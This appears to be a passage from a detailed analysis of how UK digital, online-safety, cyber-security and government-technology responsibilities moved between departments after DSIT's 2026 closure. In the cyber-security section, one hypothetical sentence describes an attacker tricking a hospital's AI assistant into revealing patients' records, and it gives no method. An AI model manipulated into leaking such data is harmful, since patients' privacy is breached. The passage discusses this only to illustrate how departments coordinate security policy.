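| Investigate and fine platforms | Ofcom | Ofcom |
| Lay codes before Parliament or direct changes | DSIT | DCMS |
| Set strategic priorities for online safety | DSIT | DCMS |
| Make regulations on children's access | DSIT | DCMS |
| Telecoms and spectrum policy | DSIT | DCMS |
| Broadcasting policy | DCMS | DCMS |

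Nandy did not need new legislation for any of this, because the Online Safety Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State". A few older telecoms powers belong to the DSIT secretary by name. Article 9 of the 2023 order that established the DSIT secretary's office in law includes a power under the Crossrail Act 2008 concerning the protection of electronic communications. Nandy holds that office, so she can presumably use these powers too.

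Ofcom now deals with one secretary of state on nearly everything it regulates, which should help when its duties compete. If Ofcom were short of staff, for instance, Nandy could say whether the Government cared more about new rules for children or reforms to broadcasting. Previously, two secretaries of state could each have called their own subject the priority.

*Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, by three researchers for the defence and security think tank RUSI, expects larger benefits. It says the old division left Ofcom and the Act "floundering between the two departments". It calls enforcement slow at best and blames this partly on confusion over which minister was responsible. That can only be a small part of the explanation, because Ofcom did not need a minister's permission to enforce the Act. The paper also considers the Act's scope as much of a problem as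 who is responsible for it. The Act does little about organised campaigns to manipulate information, and prosecutors would struggle to prove its offence of foreign interference, because they need strong evidence that a foreign state was behind the activity. Moving the Act to DCMS did not change its scope or the evidence prosecutors need.

### Social media and under-16s

The most urgent task DCMS inherited was to ban children under 16 from having social media accounts. Parliament had provided the power in April, in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. According to *The UK social media ban for children*, a guide by the law firm CMS, section 70 of the Act amends the Online Safety Act to let the secretary of state protect children from harm by requiring services to prevent or restrict their access. Ministers can do this through regulations, which are much quicker to make than a new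 Act.

Starmer's government consulted on the idea from March to May 2026 and received more than 116,000 responses, according to *Social media to be banned for under 16s in landmark government move*. Among those who responded, nine in ten parents supported a ban, and two-thirds of young people wanted to keep under-16s off at least some platforms. People with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation, so these figures are only a rough guide to public opinion.

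DSIT announced the ban on 15 June. It planned to copy Australia, which had introduced the first such ban, and to restrict livestreaming and contact from strangers on other services, such as games. The government added protections for 16- and 17-year-olds on 15 July (Shehadi, 2026, *UK embraces social media curfews for teenagers*). Apps would by default stop working for them between midnight and 6am and would not offer infinite scrolling, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed*. Burnham took office on 20 July.

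Nandy's first large announcement on online safety was about children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. In June the Government had given technology companies three months to explain how they would stop this. On 8 September Nandy told the Commons that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments" after working with DCMS and Home Office officials, but that these did not match the scale of the problem. She promised a bill requiring devices to have built-in protections, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). She also said she would reconsider whether the bill was necessary if the companies solved the problem first.

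DCMS announced the final form of the ban late on 7 December and laid the regulations before Parliament the next day. From 26 May 2027, the platforms it covers will have to use "highly-effective age checks" to keep under-16s out. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the ban applies to platforms where people can see content from other users, if the platform also has one of the following:

- an infinite feed
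- features that encourage people to keep using it, such as likes, stories or recommendation algorithms, together with prominent ways to interact with other users

DCMS expects the social media ban for under-16s to cover eleven well-known platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, X, Discord and Pinterest. The News International's *UK social media ban for under-16s to take effect in May 2027* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 platforms and reports that companies could be fined up to 10 per cent of their global revenue. Children will still be able to use messaging apps, educational sites and music services.

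The ban shows how ministers and Ofcom share the work. Ministers wrote the definition, but Ofcom will publish the list of services in May, so a platform that thinks it falls outside the definition will presumably have to persuade Ofcom. Ofcom also decides which age-checking methods are good enough. According to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), many adults will not need a new check because, for example, their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached. Ofcom will get another £20 million for its work next year from industry fees.

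| Measure | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on social media accounts for under-16s | Regulations laid, in force from 26 May 2027 |
| List of services covered | Ofcom to publish in May 2027 |
| Limits on livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s | Regulations due by May 2027 |
| Overnight curfew and no autoplay by default at 16 and 17 | Regulations due by May 2027 |
| Ban on offering features such as infinite feeds without an account | Regulations due by May 2027 |
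| Protections against nude images on devices | Bill promised in September, no date |

DCMS has kept to DSIT's timetable. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that in June the Government planned to introduce the regulations by Christmas and bring them into effect in spring 2027. DCMS's progress counts against the fear that the reorganisation would stop work for months. In July a digital policy consultant told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October, "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs". But DSIT had already obtained the legal power, run the consultation and chosen the model before DCMS took over. The regulations due by May will show more about what DCMS can do itself. Their content has already changed slightly, as DCMS now proposes to turn off autoplay for 16- and 17-year-olds instead of infinite scrolling, as planned in July.

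The ban could also push children towards unregulated services. Ofcom acknowledged this risk in a letter to the Government in June and promised to report on it during the ban's first year, according to Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under 16s*.

### The data protection regulator

For the first week after the closure, people outside government did not know which department would sponsor the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection and freedom of information law. DCMS emerged as the sponsor on 29 July, when a government spokesperson confirmed that it was now responsible for a review of the ICO, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department*. Kendall had promised an independent review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance after a workplace investigation upheld several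 allegations against John Edwards, the former commissioner. DCMS did not repeat that promise and said only that Nandy was considering advice on what to do next.

A public body's sponsor decides whether to review how that body is run, so DCMS is almost certainly the ICO's sponsor. It was also the sponsor until February 2023, according to the ICO's *Relationship with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

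Data protection law has very probably gone to DCMS too. Murray was responsible for data policy at DSIT and is now a DCMS minister, and neither Narayan nor Lloyd has data protection among their duties in BIST. They do have closely related duties. Narayan is responsible for data infrastructure, and Lloyd for Smart Data, which covers schemes that let customers have one company share their information with another. A new Smart Data scheme in the energy market, for example, would have to comply with data protection law, so BIST would need to consult DCMS about it.

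A sponsor has limited influence over what the ICO does. In January 2025 Chris Bryant, then a minister, told MPs that the ICO was independent and accountable to Parliament, and that the Government should not comment on how it used its powers (Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2025)). This independence matters more when the ICO also regulates its sponsor. DCMS now runs GDS, which handles millions of people's personal data, and Nandy will decide whether to review the regulator that would investigate any misuse of that data. Kendall was in the same position at DSIT.

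### Does online safety belong with media policy?

The fact sheet's claim that the boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media have "dissolved" is largely true for audiences. Newspapers publish video, broadcasters put programmes on YouTube, and many people see both through a social media feed. Parliament acted on a similar idea much earlier, when it created Ofcom to replace separate regulators for broadcasting and telecoms.

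The law still treats broadcasters, newspapers and social media companies differently, however. Broadcasters need a licence and have to follow rules on impartiality and accuracy. Newspapers largely regulate themselves. Social media companies need no licence, and their duties mostly concern how they design and run their services. Burnham put the three under one secretary of state without changing any of these rules. The under-16 regulations also cut across the old categories, since they ban children from some services but not others depending on features such as feeds and likes. It is useful for one department to see all of this together, but the department cannot work out what to do from the fact sheet's argument.

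The argument is weaker for telecoms. Broadband networks carry television and social media, but they also carry hospital records and bank payments. BIST could have made an equally good case for taking responsibility for telecoms as business infrastructure.

Youth policy may be a better reason for the move than the media argument. DCMS presented the ban alongside £450 million for youth services, up to 250 new youth hubs and 1,000 more youth workers. Under the old arrangement, Kendall would have restricted what teenagers could do online while Nandy funded the alternatives. One minister is now responsible for both, though it is unknown whether teenagers will go to youth clubs or switch to other apps.

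The RUSI researchers also argue that DSIT had a conflict of interest. It was trying to attract investment from large technology companies while confronting them about harm on their platforms, and the researchers say the confrontation "often lost out". Separating the two jobs should make it easier for DCMS to be firm. The conflict was real, but DSIT did not always resolve it in the companies' favour. The main evidence against the researchers' argument is the under-16 ban, one of the toughest measures any government has taken against social media companies, which DSIT announced a month before it closed.

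The government's response to disinformation will remain difficult to coordinate. When footage of a stabbing in Belfast circulated online earlier in the summer, false claims and calls to action spread with it, and violence followed. The researchers count six departments with some responsibility for such threats, down from seven before July. DCMS can lead on media literacy and platform design, but the Home Office deals with domestic threats and the Foreign Office with foreign ones, and the same campaign can easily involve both. The researchers want a new body to detect and respond to these campaigns, with access to intelligence that DCMS does not have.

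Several observers doubted that DCMS could manage so much. Ball called it "traditionally a minnow of a department with little political clout". The Record, a cyber security news site, pointed out that DCMS was also handling the renewal of the BBC's Charter, which sets out the broadcaster's purpose and governance. Whitehall sources told the site that Susannah Storey, the department's top official, had extensive experience of cyber security, but that her staff would need support from ministers.

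The department's size has not so far held back the ban, which had the prime minister's public backing, a power already in law and a fixed timetable. Any lack of influence would be more likely to affect the bill on nude images, because Nandy has to find parliamentary time for it, keep the Home Office's support and face two of the world's largest companies.

### An example: a rule about chatbots and children

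In June, Starmer's government proposed a minimum age of 18 for AI "romantic companion" chatbots. It also wanted to restrict similar role play when under-18s use other chatbots. Suppose ministers now want to turn the second idea into a rule that a general-purpose chatbot may not act as a romantic partner for anyone under 18.

DCMS would write the rule, because it has the officials who work on online harms. It could not rely on the December definition of social media, which covers platforms where people see content from other users, because a child talking to a chatbot sees only what the chatbot produces. DCMS's lawyers would have to work out whether the wider power in the Online Safety Act covers this case, or whether to use the new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. If the Online Safety Act power covers it, Nandy could sign the regulations without a signature from either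 of the other departments.

In practice she would need their agreement, because ministers normally clear a policy with colleagues whose work it affects. BIST is responsible for AI policy and would hear from companies about the cost of checking every user's age. The Cabinet Office could ask AISI's staff to test whether a determined 15-year-old could get around the restriction by talking to the chatbot, although this is quite different from the institute's usual work. Narayan could speak for both departments, but Reynolds would make the final decision in BIST.

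Ofcom would then enforce the rule, and the ICO would look at how companies handled the personal data from their age checks. Both would have had these roles before the break-up too.

Before July, DSIT could have handled the proposal from start to finish. Narayan was still the minister for both AI and online safety in June, when he wrote to MPs about Ofcom's codes on illegal content (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Minister for AI and Online Safety*, 2026). If officials who wanted investment had disagreed with officials who wanted the rule, Kendall could have decided between them in private. Now Nandy and Reynolds would have to settle the disagreement themselves or take it to the Cabinet committee on AI. That would probably be slower, but child protection would have its own secretary of state to argue for it.

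## Moving government digital services, digital identity and cyber security

Along with online safety, DCMS took over the Government Digital Service (GDS), digital identity and most of the government's work on cyber security. GDS runs GOV.UK, the government's main website, and One Login, the account people use to prove their identity to different public services. It also sets standards for the technology that departments build and buy.

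Shared systems save money only if departments use them, and departments often have reasons not to. For example, if an agency already pays a supplier for its own login system, switching to One Login would mean ending that contract, retraining staff and depending on another department's engineers. GDS can try to persuade the agency with a better product. If that fails, someone has to withhold the agency's funding or overrule its minister, and the Treasury and the Cabinet Office are best placed to do that.

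GDS's budget is too small for it to secure departments' co-operation through funding. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) put the government's digital spending at £26 billion a year, fragmented across departments, and GDS's own budget is a small fraction of that.

The table shows who was responsible for each part of this work before and after the break-up. The names of DCMS officials come from a September organisation chart published by UK Parliament.

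| Responsibility | January 2026 | Now | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK and One Login | DSIT | DCMS | Christine Bellamy |
| Digital strategy and standards for departments | DSIT | DCMS | Emily Middleton |
| AI incubator | DSIT | DCMS | Not shown on the chart |
| AI adoption in the civil service | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Ollie Ilott |
| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | DCMS | Sarah Connolly |
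| Government's own cyber security | DSIT | DCMS | Sarah Connolly |
| Cyber security policy for the economy | DSIT | DCMS | Sarah Connolly |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | DSIT | DCMS | Baroness Lloyd |

### Three departments in just over two years

GDS began in the Cabinet Office in 2011, under the minister Francis Maude. It had considerable early success in putting public services online, which Ball attributes to the Cabinet Office having the "muscle" to strong-arm reluctant departments.

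Despite that backing, GDS had only "chipped away" at the government's large, old computer systems, according to Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute in 2016. Her main example was Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. GDS and the work and pensions department failed to work together on it, and problems with the system that large contractors supplied for the trial phase cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Maude conceded that GDS would not have been under threat by then if it had reformed old systems faster. GDS remained in the Cabinet Office throughout this period.

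Starmer's ministers announced the move to DSIT within days of winning the July 2024 election (Horton, 2024, *Government relaunches DSIT as digital centre of government*). Gavin Freeguard thought it could be "a very good thing", but asked whether a fairly new department outside the traditional centre could co-ordinate the others. He was encouraged that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, seemed close to Starmer and on good terms with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury (Civil Service World, *'On reflection I feel more optimistic'*). On that view, GDS's authority rested partly on Kyle's relationships, and by September 2025 Liz Kendall had replaced him.

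DSIT also struggled to find someone to run GDS. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* reports that the department gave up trying to recruit a chief digital officer and relied on a series of interim leaders until its top official, Emran Mian, took on the responsibility. At one point, five of the eight people with digital remits on DSIT's management team were interim.

The select committee concluded in June that delays from the 2024 move, combined with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans. It thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre all along. But according to Trendall, it considered another move unrealistic so late in the parliament, and asked ministers to give GDS clear leadership and the power to deliver in its existing department. The Government's response was due on 20 July, the day Burnham took office. By 22 July he had moved GDS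 again, to a department the committee had not suggested.

Computer Weekly doubted that DCMS would have the authority to push change on departments that had resisted it for years. DSIT had little such authority either, so the loss may be smaller than critics fear. Disruption to staff is more certain, since they face another reorganisation after one in 2024.

DCMS has divided GDS between two directors general. Bellamy runs the products, and Middleton works with departments on strategy, data and how they buy technology. In August Susannah Storey, the top official at DCMS, replaced Mian as head of the government's digital and data profession, which covers specialists in every department (Civil Service World's *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (2026)). This gives DCMS some influence in other departments, but the head of the profession still has a department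 to run as well, as Mian did.

The team arrived with overdue work. In May, Mian (2026) told MPs in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* that DSIT would miss its dates for five recommendations on AI and digital government because of limited resources and restructuring. He set three new dates, all of which fell after DSIT closed: September for a framework for buying AI, the autumn for measuring outdated technology and December for work on digital leadership.

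GDS also has to deliver a roadmap for digital government that Starmer's ministers published in January. In *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision*, Dunlop and Rowland liked the future the roadmap described but thought it did not adequately explain how to get there. Some of what GDS fails to deliver over the next year will therefore have causes that predate the break-up.

### AI adoption and the people who build the tools

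Under the July arrangement, the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption across the civil service, while DCMS continues to modernise government and public services through GDS. These jobs overlap a good deal, because modernising a service now often means adding AI to it, though the fact sheet presents them as separate.

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence falls within this overlap. At first it was "technically based in Cabinet Office, but reporting to No. 10", Laura Gilbert told MPs, according to UK Parliament. It moved to DSIT after the 2024 election and later became part of GDS, so it went to DCMS with the rest of GDS in July. Burnham has therefore brought responsibility for AI adoption back to the centre of government but left the incubator's engineers outside it.

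DCMS's September chart shows the Government Chief AI Officer in Middleton's half of GDS but does not name the incubator. The official whose title covers AI throughout government therefore works in DCMS, although another department leads on getting the civil service to use AI.

Suppose the Cabinet Office wants job centres to use an AI tool that drafts letters to claimants. The AI Taskforce could make this a priority and press the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take part. The incubator's engineers, in DCMS, could build the tool, and Middleton's staff could advise on data and any supplier contract. DWP would have to train its staff and change how they work. If Lisa Nandy wanted the same engineers to improve GOV.UK first, the Taskforce would have to persuade her or ask Burnham to step in.

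The fact sheet does not provide for a body or process to co-ordinate the two sides. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in the Cabinet Office and BIST, while Ian Murray and Baroness Lloyd cover digital subjects in DCMS. None of the three works in both the Cabinet Office and DCMS. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI could settle a serious dispute, but ministers will not want to meet about minor matters such as a few engineers' timetable. Day-to-day co-ordination probably depends on Ilott, who runs the Taskforce, getting on with Middleton and Storey.

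There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way. Getting a department to adopt AI mostly means changing jobs and priorities, and the Cabinet Office has more authority to insist on those changes. Building the tools takes engineers, who benefit from being near the people who run One Login and other shared systems. The division would work better if the Cabinet Office had a formal say over what the incubator builds.

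Some specialists think it was wrong to separate the subjects at all. Civil Service World's comment article *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned that splitting AI policy from digital and data policy could make good decisions harder. Data is the clearest example, because an AI tool for job centres needs accurate records that different systems can read. The Government Chief Data Officer, like the Chief AI Officer, is in DCMS.

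### The Institute for Government's case against the split

Heloise Dunlop's main example of what is wrong with the break-up is the separation of AI from GDS. She writes that AI is an "expansive and ill-defined policy area", so it helped to have it in the same department as GDS. The AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, and GDS is in neither.

Dunlop also doubts that moving AI to the centre will speed up its adoption, because GDS struggled to transform public services when it was in the Cabinet Office. She expects co-ordination to become harder because three departments now share the work, each with a wider brief than DSIT had. She says the costs of new IT, aligning civil servants' salaries and lost productivity can reach hundreds of millions of pounds. Businesses and research institutions that had benefited from a dedicated department also face uncertainty.

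She concludes that the change is "a mistake", but that it is done. She asks Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities rather than reverse the change, and warns that confusion will otherwise do real harm in an area where Britain had been making progress.

The Government has defended the changes in general terms. A spokesperson replying to The Record repeated the argument of the July written statement and did not mention GDS's new location. On AI adoption, the fact sheet refers to the "urgency" of transforming the civil service, which may explain why the Cabinet Office took the lead but not why GDS went elsewhere.

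Dunlop's point about the Cabinet Office also weakens one of the complaints about DCMS. If GDS struggled even with the Cabinet Office's backing, its location may matter less than people assume. The select committee knew this history and still concluded that the Cabinet Office was the right place for GDS. Dunlop and the committee agree that repeated moves do damage and that leadership should be clearer, which the Government could achieve without another move.

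### What is left of digital identity

Starmer's government planned a national digital ID, led at first by DSIT. Kendall wrote to the select committee about it in September 2025 (DSIT, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Starmer later moved the policy to the Cabinet Office, which Computer Weekly took as a sign of his frustration with DSIT. He also dropped plans to make the ID compulsory and to require it in employment checks, but still intended to introduce a single voluntary ID across government services. Burnham, who had opposed the compulsory version, scrapped the whole scheme in his first week as prime minister.

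No. 10 announced that the money intended for digital ID would help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills. According to Ball, Darren Jones, formerly a senior minister under Starmer, then said that the scheme had never been costed. If so, it is hard to see how No. 10 could know how much it had saved.

An earlier ministerial answer supports Jones. In January an MP asked how much the culture department would cut from its budget to help fund digital ID. Murray (2026), in *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, gave no figure, replying that the policy was still in development and that the costs would be met "within the existing Spending Review settlements", meaning the budgets departments already had. So there was apparently no separate fund for Burnham to redirect. Cancelling the scheme could still have freed money in those budgets, but No. 10 would need an estimate of the cost before it could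 promise bill-payers a particular sum.

The cancellation left DCMS to run One Login, the GOV.UK Wallet, which holds official documents on a phone, and presumably the digital driving licence planned for the wallet, according to Computer Weekly. Murray (2026) reported in *Electronic Government* in March that 13.2 million people had used One Login to prove their identity. They can then apply for a public service online without posting a passport. This use is much narrower than that of a national ID, which people might also have shown to an employer or a bank.

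DCMS is also responsible for wider digital identity policy, including policy on the private companies that sell identity checks. Computer Weekly suggested it might be good if the government's own products became a lower priority, because private companies could then build a market without competition from a government app. A minister could reasonably argue instead that people should be able to prove who they are without paying a company or giving it their data. Nandy now has to choose between these approaches or combine them.

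The reorganisation did bring work on digital identity together. Until July, the Cabinet Office made identity policy, which Starmer had moved there, while DSIT ran One Login. Both are now in DCMS, although Connolly is responsible for the policy and Bellamy for One Login.

### Cyber security in DCMS

DCMS protects the government's own systems from attack and makes cyber security policy for the rest of the economy. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations and helps them deal with serious attacks, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and was never in DSIT.

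Responsibility for securing the government's own systems has moved twice in fourteen months. Starmer transferred it from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025 so that GDS could use the expertise. DCMS's September chart shows the Government Cyber Unit reporting to Connolly, apparently outside GDS, whose products group has its own resilience and cyber security team. The unit now works alongside the officials who set cyber policy for companies, which has some advantages but is not quite what Starmer intended.

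Baroness Lloyd, who had been the cyber security minister since September 2025, kept the brief when it moved to DCMS. According to The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy*, she had promised a National Cyber Action Plan for that summer. The plan, a strategy for defending the economy against criminals and hostile states, had been expected in July, but Starmer's resignation delayed it.

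The Record also points out that the break-up separated work on AI security from cyber security for the first time, because AISI went to the Cabinet Office. This worried several people in the industry. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Yogesh Agarwal, who runs the company RightCue, said that AI systems give attackers new ways in, while the data and computers that AI depends on need ordinary cyber defences. He feared that rules and guidance would become less coordinated.

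For example, an attacker might trick a hospital's AI assistant into revealing patients' records. AISI's researchers might understand the weakness in the model, but DCMS would write the hospital's cyber security rules and the National Cyber Security Centre would advise it. Before July, AISI and the officials responsible for those rules were in the same department. They can still share what they know, but officials have to arrange it.

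Grace Carter of the software company Elastic made the weaker point that cyber security now belongs to a department whose name does not mention it, which was also true of DSIT. Jake Taylor of Filigran, another technology company, saw some logic in the move because DCMS also handles telecoms and other infrastructure that attackers might target. He thought the move could prove astute or simply add complexity.

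### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

DCMS also took over the largest cyber security bill in years. Kendall had sponsored it, according to the UK Parliament. The bill updates 2018 rules that require organisations such as energy, water and healthcare providers to protect their computer systems. It extends those rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and sets deadlines for reporting incidents. It also lets ministers instruct companies on national security grounds.

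In July James Morris, who heads the cyber think tank CSBR, warned that closing DSIT could stall the bill, according to Pinsent Masons. Keeping Lloyd in post reduced that risk, because a new minister would have had six weeks to learn the bill's details before the Lords examined it line by line. The Lords began that stage on 1 September, as planned.

The timetable may still have slipped. The Record reported in July that the Government wanted the bill passed in 2026, but by September NCC Group, a cyber security company, thought it would probably become law in early 2027, with the new rules fully in force by 2028–29 (*Expert commentary*, 2026). Any delay probably has more to do with the 64 amendments about risky suppliers that the Government added on 24 August than with the break-up. NCC Group expected ministers to return with a revised version in the autumn to give peers more time to understand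 it.

Under these amendments, ministers could stop an essential service from using a supplier that threatens national security. For example, a water company might plan to buy control equipment from a manufacturer with links to a hostile state. The process would work roughly like this:

1. The company decides whether the purchase meets the criteria in government guidance and, if it does, can refer it to the government voluntarily.
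2. Officials investigate within time limits set in regulations.
3. If they find a serious risk, a minister can issue a direction about the equipment, which in practice might block the purchase or require the company to remove equipment it already has.
4. The minister publishes a notice that a direction exists, and reports to Parliament each year on how the power has worked.

Ministers could later make referrals compulsory for some purchases, if both Houses approved the regulations. They could also extend the power to organisations that the 2018 rules do not cover, again with Parliament's approval.

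The Government had not decided which department would use the power. DCMS's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a memorandum to a Lords committee, explains that either DCMS or the Cabinet Office might issue the directions. The amendments therefore give the power to both "the Secretary of State" and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, usually a senior Cabinet Office minister. The Chancellor of the Duchy is not a secretary of state, so the bill has to name the post separately.

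Peers asked about this wording on 1 September. Lloyd replied that it was there "to anticipate any unforeseen machinery of government changes", according to Westminster Brief. The memorandum, written eight days earlier, gives a more immediate reason, that ministers had not yet chosen between two existing departments. Both explanations can be true, because with both offices in the Act, a future prime minister could move this work between DCMS and the Cabinet Office without changing the law.

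That flexibility meant peers were examining a strong power without knowing who would use it. NCC Group noted that, during the debates, they had raised concerns about accountability after DSIT's closure. There are arguments for giving the power to either department. DCMS has the cyber security officials and is responsible for the bill, while the Cabinet Office is better placed to weigh national security against the cost to several industries at once. But the Investment Security Unit, which already makes similar judgements about takeovers, moved from the Cabinet Office to BIST in July. If a hostile state's company tried both to buy a British water firm and to sell it equipment, BIST would examine the takeover and another department would examine the equipment.

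## Completing the transfer: law, money, staff and parliamentary checks

Seven weeks after Burnham closed DSIT, a small number of its policy areas and some of its corporate functions (usually services such as personnel, finance and office space) still had no settled department. Ministers told MPs this in a letter of 8 September, which MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) summarises. They expected to finalise the arrangements by the end of that month.

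A minister can take over a policy in a day by starting to make the decisions, but contracts, budgets, pay scales and computers take much longer to move. DSIT's creation in February 2023 and the slower transfer of GDS in July 2024 provide timetables for comparison.

### Ministers' oaths and legal titles

Reynolds and Nandy formally became secretaries of state for their enlarged departments on 21 July. *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade* (2026), the new business department's home page on GOV.UK, is dated 21:51 the previous evening.

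The ministers' titles changed faster than their legal offices. The Privy Council's record for Reynolds includes "Business and Trade" in brackets, which is most likely still his office's legal name, because a 2023 order made the office a corporation sole under that name. Until another order changes the name, Reynolds probably has to use it in BIST's leases and contracts.

Louise Haigh's position is different because the Cabinet Office has no secretary of state of its own in the usual sense. She signed the September letter as First Secretary of State and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, according to the Science and Technology Committee's list of publications. Lawyers treat the Chancellor of the Duchy as a separate office, so an order that moves property to that office has to name it.

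### How the 2023 order worked

Sunak's February 2023 reorganisation needed one order for four departments. That order, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero*, came into force twelve weeks after the announcement. The last column of the table applies the same intervals to Burnham's announcement.

| Stage | Date in 2023 | Time since DSIT opened | Same interval after 21 July 2026 |
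|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT opens | 7 February | None | 21 July |
| The King makes the order | 4 April | 8 weeks | 15 September |
| Ministers lay it before Parliament | 13 April | 9 weeks | 24 September |
| It comes into force | 3 May | 12 weeks | 14 October |

The lawyers who drafted the order did not list every duty that had moved. They defined a "digital function", for example, as anything that had been the culture secretary's responsibility immediately before 6 February 2023 and that the technology secretary had since taken over. They then attached legal consequences to the whole category. For DSIT, the order did five things:

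1. It made the technology secretary a corporation sole, with an official seal.
2. It transferred a few powers that earlier Acts had given to a particular minister.
3. It transferred property, rights and liabilities from the four ministers who had previously done the work.
4. It allowed the technology secretary to continue anything those ministers had left unfinished, including court cases.
5. It changed the meaning of older laws and documents, so that a reference to the previous minister included the new one.

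If a broadband company was suing the culture secretary in early 2023 over a cancelled subsidy, the technology secretary could take over the defence from 3 May without either side having to start the case again. Officials could also keep using forms with the old department's name.

The second step covered a mix of powers. Several concerned protecting telecoms networks during railway building. Others, under the Digital Economy Act 2017, let public bodies share personal data to improve services, recover debts or detect fraud. The order also made the technology secretary's certificate conclusive proof that an old document was genuine, even if the document came from one of five earlier secretaries of state. The earliest of these was the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, whose department was responsible for science until 2007.

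A schedule then corrected Acts that named departments, including the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967, which lists the departments the parliamentary ombudsman can investigate.

### No sign yet of a 2026 order

The Government had apparently not made an equivalent order by early December 2026, almost twenty weeks after the announcement. An order on the 2023 timetable would have been in force by mid-October.

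Starmer took much longer than Sunak. He moved GDS to DSIT on 24 July 2024, but the order that apparently gave legal effect to the move became available only on 13 May 2025, more than nine months later, according to UK Parliament's *Transfer of Functions (Digital Government) Order 2025 Work package* (2025). At the same pace, the order for Burnham's changes would appear in May 2027, so having no order by December is slow but not unusual.

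There is a practical reason to delay the transfer order. The 2023 order transferred the property that went with each function to whichever minister had taken over that function before the King made the order. In September 2026 ministers were still deciding who was responsible for what, so an order in the same form would have worked badly then.

Most policy work can continue without an order. Property and contracts are more awkward, because those held by DSIT seem to have passed to Nandy, although much of the department's work went to Reynolds and Haigh.

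If DSIT had signed a five-year contract in 2025 for the computers on which AISI tests AI models, for example, the contract would name the technology secretary, an office that Nandy appears to hold. It would still belong to that office, although AISI now works for the Cabinet Office. The supplier would have no reason to complain as long as someone paid the bills, but if it disputed a bill, it would have to deal with one department's lawyers and another department's engineers.

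The Cabinet Office could ask each DSIT supplier to sign a new agreement, but that would take a great deal of time. An order would move all the contracts at once without anyone's signature. It would have to name Haigh's office or another Cabinet Office minister. In 2023, when units moved the other way, into DSIT, the order had to name the ministers they came from: the Minister for the Cabinet Office for the Geospatial Commission, and the Chancellor of the Duchy for the Office for Science and Technology Strategy.

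Powers that belong to the technology secretary by name are a smaller problem. The data-sharing powers of 2017 cover both digital and scientific work. If Nandy holds them all, Reynolds might have to ask her to use one for a research programme he runs. This would be inconvenient but probably rare.

### Moving the budget

Parliament votes money to departments through documents called Estimates. The Main Estimates for 2026–27 gave DSIT its own budget, out of planned spending of £17.3 billion. Burnham abolished the department less than four months into that financial year, so most of the money was still unspent.

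The Supplementary Estimates normally correct this. The Treasury usually publishes them early in the new year, and the Commons votes on them before the financial year ends on 31 March. The budgets for DSIT's former work have therefore probably not formally moved yet, which is normal for December. In the meantime, departments normally agree which of them will pay each bill and settle the accounts between themselves later.

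Sunak had better timing because he created DSIT just over seven weeks before the end of a financial year, and it soon had a full year's budget under its own name. Burnham's officials have to divide the budget for a year that had already started, including costs that DSIT's teams shared.

Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked Reynolds for the figures on 22 July. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026), he wanted them in the four categories that the Treasury uses:

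| Category | What it covers | Example from DSIT's work |
|---|---|---|
| Resource DEL | Day-to-day spending within a fixed limit | Officials' salaries |
| Capital DEL | Investment within a fixed limit | Most research grants |
| Resource AME | Day-to-day costs that are hard to predict or control | A change in the expected cost of a legal claim |
| Capital AME | Investment that is hard to predict or control | Some loans |

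DEL stands for departmental expenditure limit and AME for annually managed expenditure. Byrne also asked what liabilities BIST had inherited from DSIT. The question is sensible because DSIT funded long research programmes. A grant it promised in 2025 may still need paying in 2029, so a budget that looks generous may already be committed.

Some answers came out around the time of the October Budget, though not all of the exact figures.

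### Accounting officers

Each department has a principal accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends its money. The Treasury normally appoints the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, to this role. According to DSIT, Emran Mian signed the department's final review of the year as both permanent secretary and principal accounting officer.

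An accounting officer has to object if a minister wants to spend money improperly or wastefully. If Reynolds wanted the Sovereign AI Fund to make an investment that officials thought was poor value, BIST's accounting officer could ask him for a written instruction. Reynolds could then go ahead, but Parliament's auditors would learn of the objection. This safeguard works only if everyone knows who must approve each payment.

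The three-way split made this step easier than creating a new department would have. DCMS (under Susannah Storey), the Cabinet Office and BIST's predecessor already had permanent secretaries, so the Treasury did not have to fill a new post. But each permanent secretary now needs a revised statement of their responsibilities, because DSIT's 2026 statement describes a chain of accountability that leads to Mian.

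Accountability for the new OPMC is less clear. If the office shares the Cabinet Office's budget, the Cabinet Office's accounting officer presumably answers for the AI Taskforce's spending, even though the taskforce's chair reports directly to the prime minister.

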